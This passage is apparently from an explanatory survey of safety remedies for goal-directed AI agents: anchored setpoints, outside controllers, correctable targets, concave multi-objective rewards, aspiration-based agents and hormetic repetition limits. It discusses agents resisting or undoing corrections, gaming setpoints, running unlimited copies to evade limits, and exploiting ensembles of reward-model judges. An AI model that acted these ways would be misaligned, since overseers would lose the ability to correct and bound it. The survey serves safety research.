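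Millidge and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, their agent adapted faster than a standard learner but still needed some retraining. They attribute this to imprecise value estimates. Another possible reason is that each estimate depends on how the agent behaved while learning, which may not suit its new need. The evidence from brains is preliminary. Researchers recorded 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, and the responses of 7 depended on whether the reward was juice or banana.

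Beren Millidge notes that the hypothalamus, a small brain region that regulates hunger, thirst and temperature, uses fairly simple feedback loops to steer a much larger learning system. Insects have similar loops without a cortex, so the mechanism is probably simple. Millidge infers that some learning algorithm must let an outside system change an agent's goals while its behaviour stays coherent. AI designers could then use that algorithm to correct a faulty reward or limit how hard an agent optimises.

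Brains show that this kind of control is possible, but the salt experiment doesn't show how they achieve it. The rats could have planned ahead using a model of what each lever does. An ordinary learner can also adapt to needs it has experienced before, if it receives its internal state as an input.

Millidge doubts that such control would survive self-modification. He suspects that many people would remove their own control loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building up tolerance. The agent must therefore be unable to modify the controller. The controller also needs setpoints, and if it learns them from the agent's past states, they drift as before. It can also adjust only needs that the agent already tracks. The simulated rats could revalue salt because Millidge and colleagues gave them a built-in estimate of how much salt to expect.

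### Targets that people can change

Control from outside also fails if the agent resists changes to its targets. Pihlakas worries that an agent with one unbounded goal may evade, resist or undo corrections when human needs change. Pihlakas argues that an agent with several bounded goals should adapt more easily because less is at stake in each change.

An agent has little reason to resist a setpoint change made in small increments if it doesn't foresee the whole series. Suppose an agent is at its setpoint of 10, its penalty is the squared distance from the setpoint, and it judges changes by its current setpoint. If a designer moves the setpoint to 0, the agent expects a penalty of 100 per time step for following it. If the designer instead moves the setpoint one unit at a time and lets the agent settle in between, the agent expects a penalty of only 1 per time step from each change.

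However, an agent tolerant enough to accept a one-unit correction to a target will also accept a one-unit error, and a series of such errors can move the target any distance. Pihlakas also warns that others could manipulate a homeostatic agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range. The agent should therefore tolerate changes only from an authorised source, and someone has to keep a record of the original targets. The case for tolerance has so far been argued but not shown experimentally.

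### Several concave objectives

An objective is concave if each further improvement is worth no more than the one before. Pihlakas proposes training agents on several such objectives at once, for example with the reward

−Σᵢ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of objective i. One hope is that the other objectives will limit the damage from a wrong setpoint.

Suppose ten goals all depend on how much energy a robot keeps in reserve. Nine have setpoints of 10 units, but the tenth has a faulty setpoint of 110. With equal weights and squared drives, the best compromise is the average, 20. The other goals remove most of the error, but the faulty setpoint still has the most influence. With absolute distances, the best compromise is the median, 10, and the faulty setpoint has no effect. But absolute distances no longer discourage the agent from sacrificing one goal for another, which was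 a main reason for using several goals.

If all ten setpoints are wrong in the same direction, neither method helps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for groups of AI judges that score a language model's responses. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ]

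The table gives this variance as a share of a single judge's.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90.1% |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 judges to 100 barely helps. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions, so close agreement may mean only that the judges make the same mistake. The comparison to setpoints is an analogy, but the formula applies directly to the compromise between equally weighted squared drives.

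Searching through more options increases the harm from shared errors. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how far the winning score can overstate quality grows with the square root of log K for K candidates. With 1,000 candidates and ten judges whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the bound on the average overstatement is about 1.2 if the errors are independent and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.5.

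In experiments with language models, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones. Groups whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a group of reward models grows, it converges on the right result if the models are unbiased and on a biased result if they share a bias.

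Setpoints learned by the same rule from the same experience are likely to share errors. A long famine, for example, could lower an agent's setpoints for stored energy, body fat and activity together. Adding more running averages would therefore help less than combining setpoints from different sources, such as one that is fixed, one inferred from people and one found by an outer search.

Giving an agent several objectives also limits it less if it can delegate. It could attend to its other goals while a copy with only one goal works without limit. Pihlakas replies that a well-designed agent would count the copy's side effects against its own goals, but this covers only side effects that bear on those goals. Training is also difficult, and Pihlakas reports that standard reinforcement-learning agents do poorly on grid-world tests of homeostasis and balancing.

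### Aiming for an amount instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators are developing agents that don't maximise a reward at all. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* defines the goal as making the expected total of some quantity equal a given aspiration. For a single quantity, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation and after each action.
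2. For each action, it finds the achievable total closest to its current aspiration.
3. It chooses one action whose total is at or below the aspiration and one at or above it, then picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.
4. In the new situation, it sets its next aspiration at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals.

In symbols, suppose the chosen action has an achievable range from Q₋ to Q₊ and an aspiration of E, and the next situation has a range from V₋ to V₊. The next aspiration is

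E' = V₋ + [(E − Q₋)/(Q₊ − Q₋)] × (V₊ − V₋)

For example, suppose a robot's target is an expected gain of 4 units of charge. It reaches the charger on three trips in four, and can then take either 4 or 8 units. Its expected gain per trip can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 units, and 4 is a third of the way up that range. If the robot reaches the charger, its new target is also a third of the way from 4 to 8, so it takes 8 units with probability 1/3 and 4 units otherwise. It gains 4 units on average, but gains nothing on a quarter of its trips.

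An agent can meet an aspiration without staying near a setpoint. For example, an agent that aims for an expected energy level of 10 could toss a coin to choose between levels of 0 and 20.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities. They prove that it meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. Many policies usually meet the aspiration, so a designer can add safety criteria, such as a preference for predictable outcomes or for actions resembling those of a trusted policy. Dima and colleagues advise against letting the agent fully optimise any of these criteria, and suggest that it choose actions at random, with safer actions more likely.

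An agent that only has to get the average right gains nothing by making the outcome more certain. If the designer also told it to minimise the variance, it could always do a little more to reduce it, so its effort could be unlimited.

Learning makes the method less reliable. The agents in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, which had to estimate the achievable totals from experience, showed promise in slot-machine tasks but fell short in more complex ones. Early in training they underestimated what their actions would achieve, so they chose maximising actions and overshot, whatever their aspiration. Later they compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode. A simpler method, which subtracts each reward from the remaining aspiration, was more stable, but it can fail when the agent has already received too much. In one example, an agent aiming for 10 gets 15 half the time and cannot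 give any back, so it averages 12.5.

In all of this work, the aspiration comes from outside the algorithm. If the agent learned it, the earlier failures would return. Suppose totals from 0 to 100 are achievable, and the aspiration starts at 10 and rises by 5% whenever the average over a batch of episodes meets it. The algorithm reliably meets every achievable aspiration, so the aspiration rises after every batch and reaches 100 after 48 batches, at which point the agent is a maximiser. Dima and colleagues mention that a higher level of an agent could set aspirations for lower levels while itself maximising some objective.

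An aspiration that follows the agent's past totals would drift like a setpoint without an anchor. If totals have a standard deviation of 10 and the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards each one, it typically drifts about 10 units over 10,000 episodes.

### Limits on repetition

Henry (2025) proposes hormetic alignment, which limits how often an agent repeats an action. In hormesis, small doses help and large doses harm. In the model, each action sets off a short, pleasant a-process and a longer, unpleasant b-process, as in opponent-process accounts of addiction. The combined long-run effect of the two processes determines the best rate of repetition and the rate at which the benefit reaches zero.

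Henry applied this to an AI system that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. For steady demand of about one paperclip an hour, the best rate was 0.015 paperclips per minute and the limit was 0.025. For a single batch, the best number was 5 paperclips and the limit was 12.

These numbers depend on a person's choice. Henry adjusted one parameter, which sets how easily repetition triggers the b-process, until the best rate matched the demand. Calling this parameter E and keeping the model's other default values, the limit for steady production is

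0.02 × √((E² − 75)/50) paperclips per minute

which gives 0.025 when E is 12.4 but only 0.009 when E is 9.2. Below about 8.7, making paperclips is never worthwhile. (Henry's text gives 9.2 for steady production and 12.4 for the batch, but the published steady rates match 12.4, so the paper appears to swap the two.) Lowering the parameter by a quarter thus cuts the limit by about two thirds, and an agent that learned it would have to learn it accurately.

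Henry intends agents to learn most of their limits. People would set the parameters for some behaviours. The agent would estimate the parameters for similar behaviours and ask a person when it found no match. Henry acknowledges that nearly identical behaviours may need different limits in different contexts, and that some parameter values produce no limit.

In Henry's model, the b-process makes the agent stop because the agent counts it as a later unpleasant effect of acting. This limit depends on a long planning horizon. If the horizon is short, the pleasant effects dominate and the agent always prefers more. In people with addictions, the b-process instead drives them to take more of a drug. An agent rewarded for relief from the b-process would likewise have a reason to repeat the action more often.

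The limit also applies only to the repetitions it counts, so an agent restricted to 1.5 paperclips an hour could run 100 copies of itself and make 150 an hour. Henry's evidence comes from simulations.

### How the remedies compare

In the table, "unlimited pressure" covers both targets that keep rising and endless effort to make sure of a fixed one.

| Remedy | Setpoint drifts | Agent games the setpoint | Unlimited pressure returns | Main cost |
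|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and anchors | Limited | Limits what a single move can gain, but not repeated moves | A ceiling stops rising targets, but not endless checking | Someone must choose safe values, and justified changes meet resistance |
| Signals the agent cannot influence | Blocked, except for errors in the signal | Blocked | Not blocked | Few suitable signals, especially when serving people |
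| Updates only between episodes | Continues, but people can inspect it | Blocked within an episode | Not blocked | No adaptation during an episode |
| Control from outside | Blocked only if the controller's own setpoints are stable | Blocked while the controller is out of reach | Stops pursuit once needs are met, if the controller works | The designer must list the needs in advance |
| Targets that people can change | People can correct it if they notice | Not blocked, and others may manipulate the agent | People can lower the target | The agent may accept bad changes as easily as good ones |
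| Several concave objectives | Reduces the effect of independent errors, but not shared ones | Not blocked | Reduced where goals compete | Hard to train, and needs varied sources of setpoints |
| Aiming for a given amount | Not blocked if the aspiration is learned | Little incentive, unless a higher level maximises | Blocked while the aspiration is moderate | Needs accurate predictions and controls only the average |
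| Limits on repetition | Not blocked if the limits are learned | Not blocked, because the agent can use copies | Limits the actions it counts | Small parameter errors can change the limit greatly |
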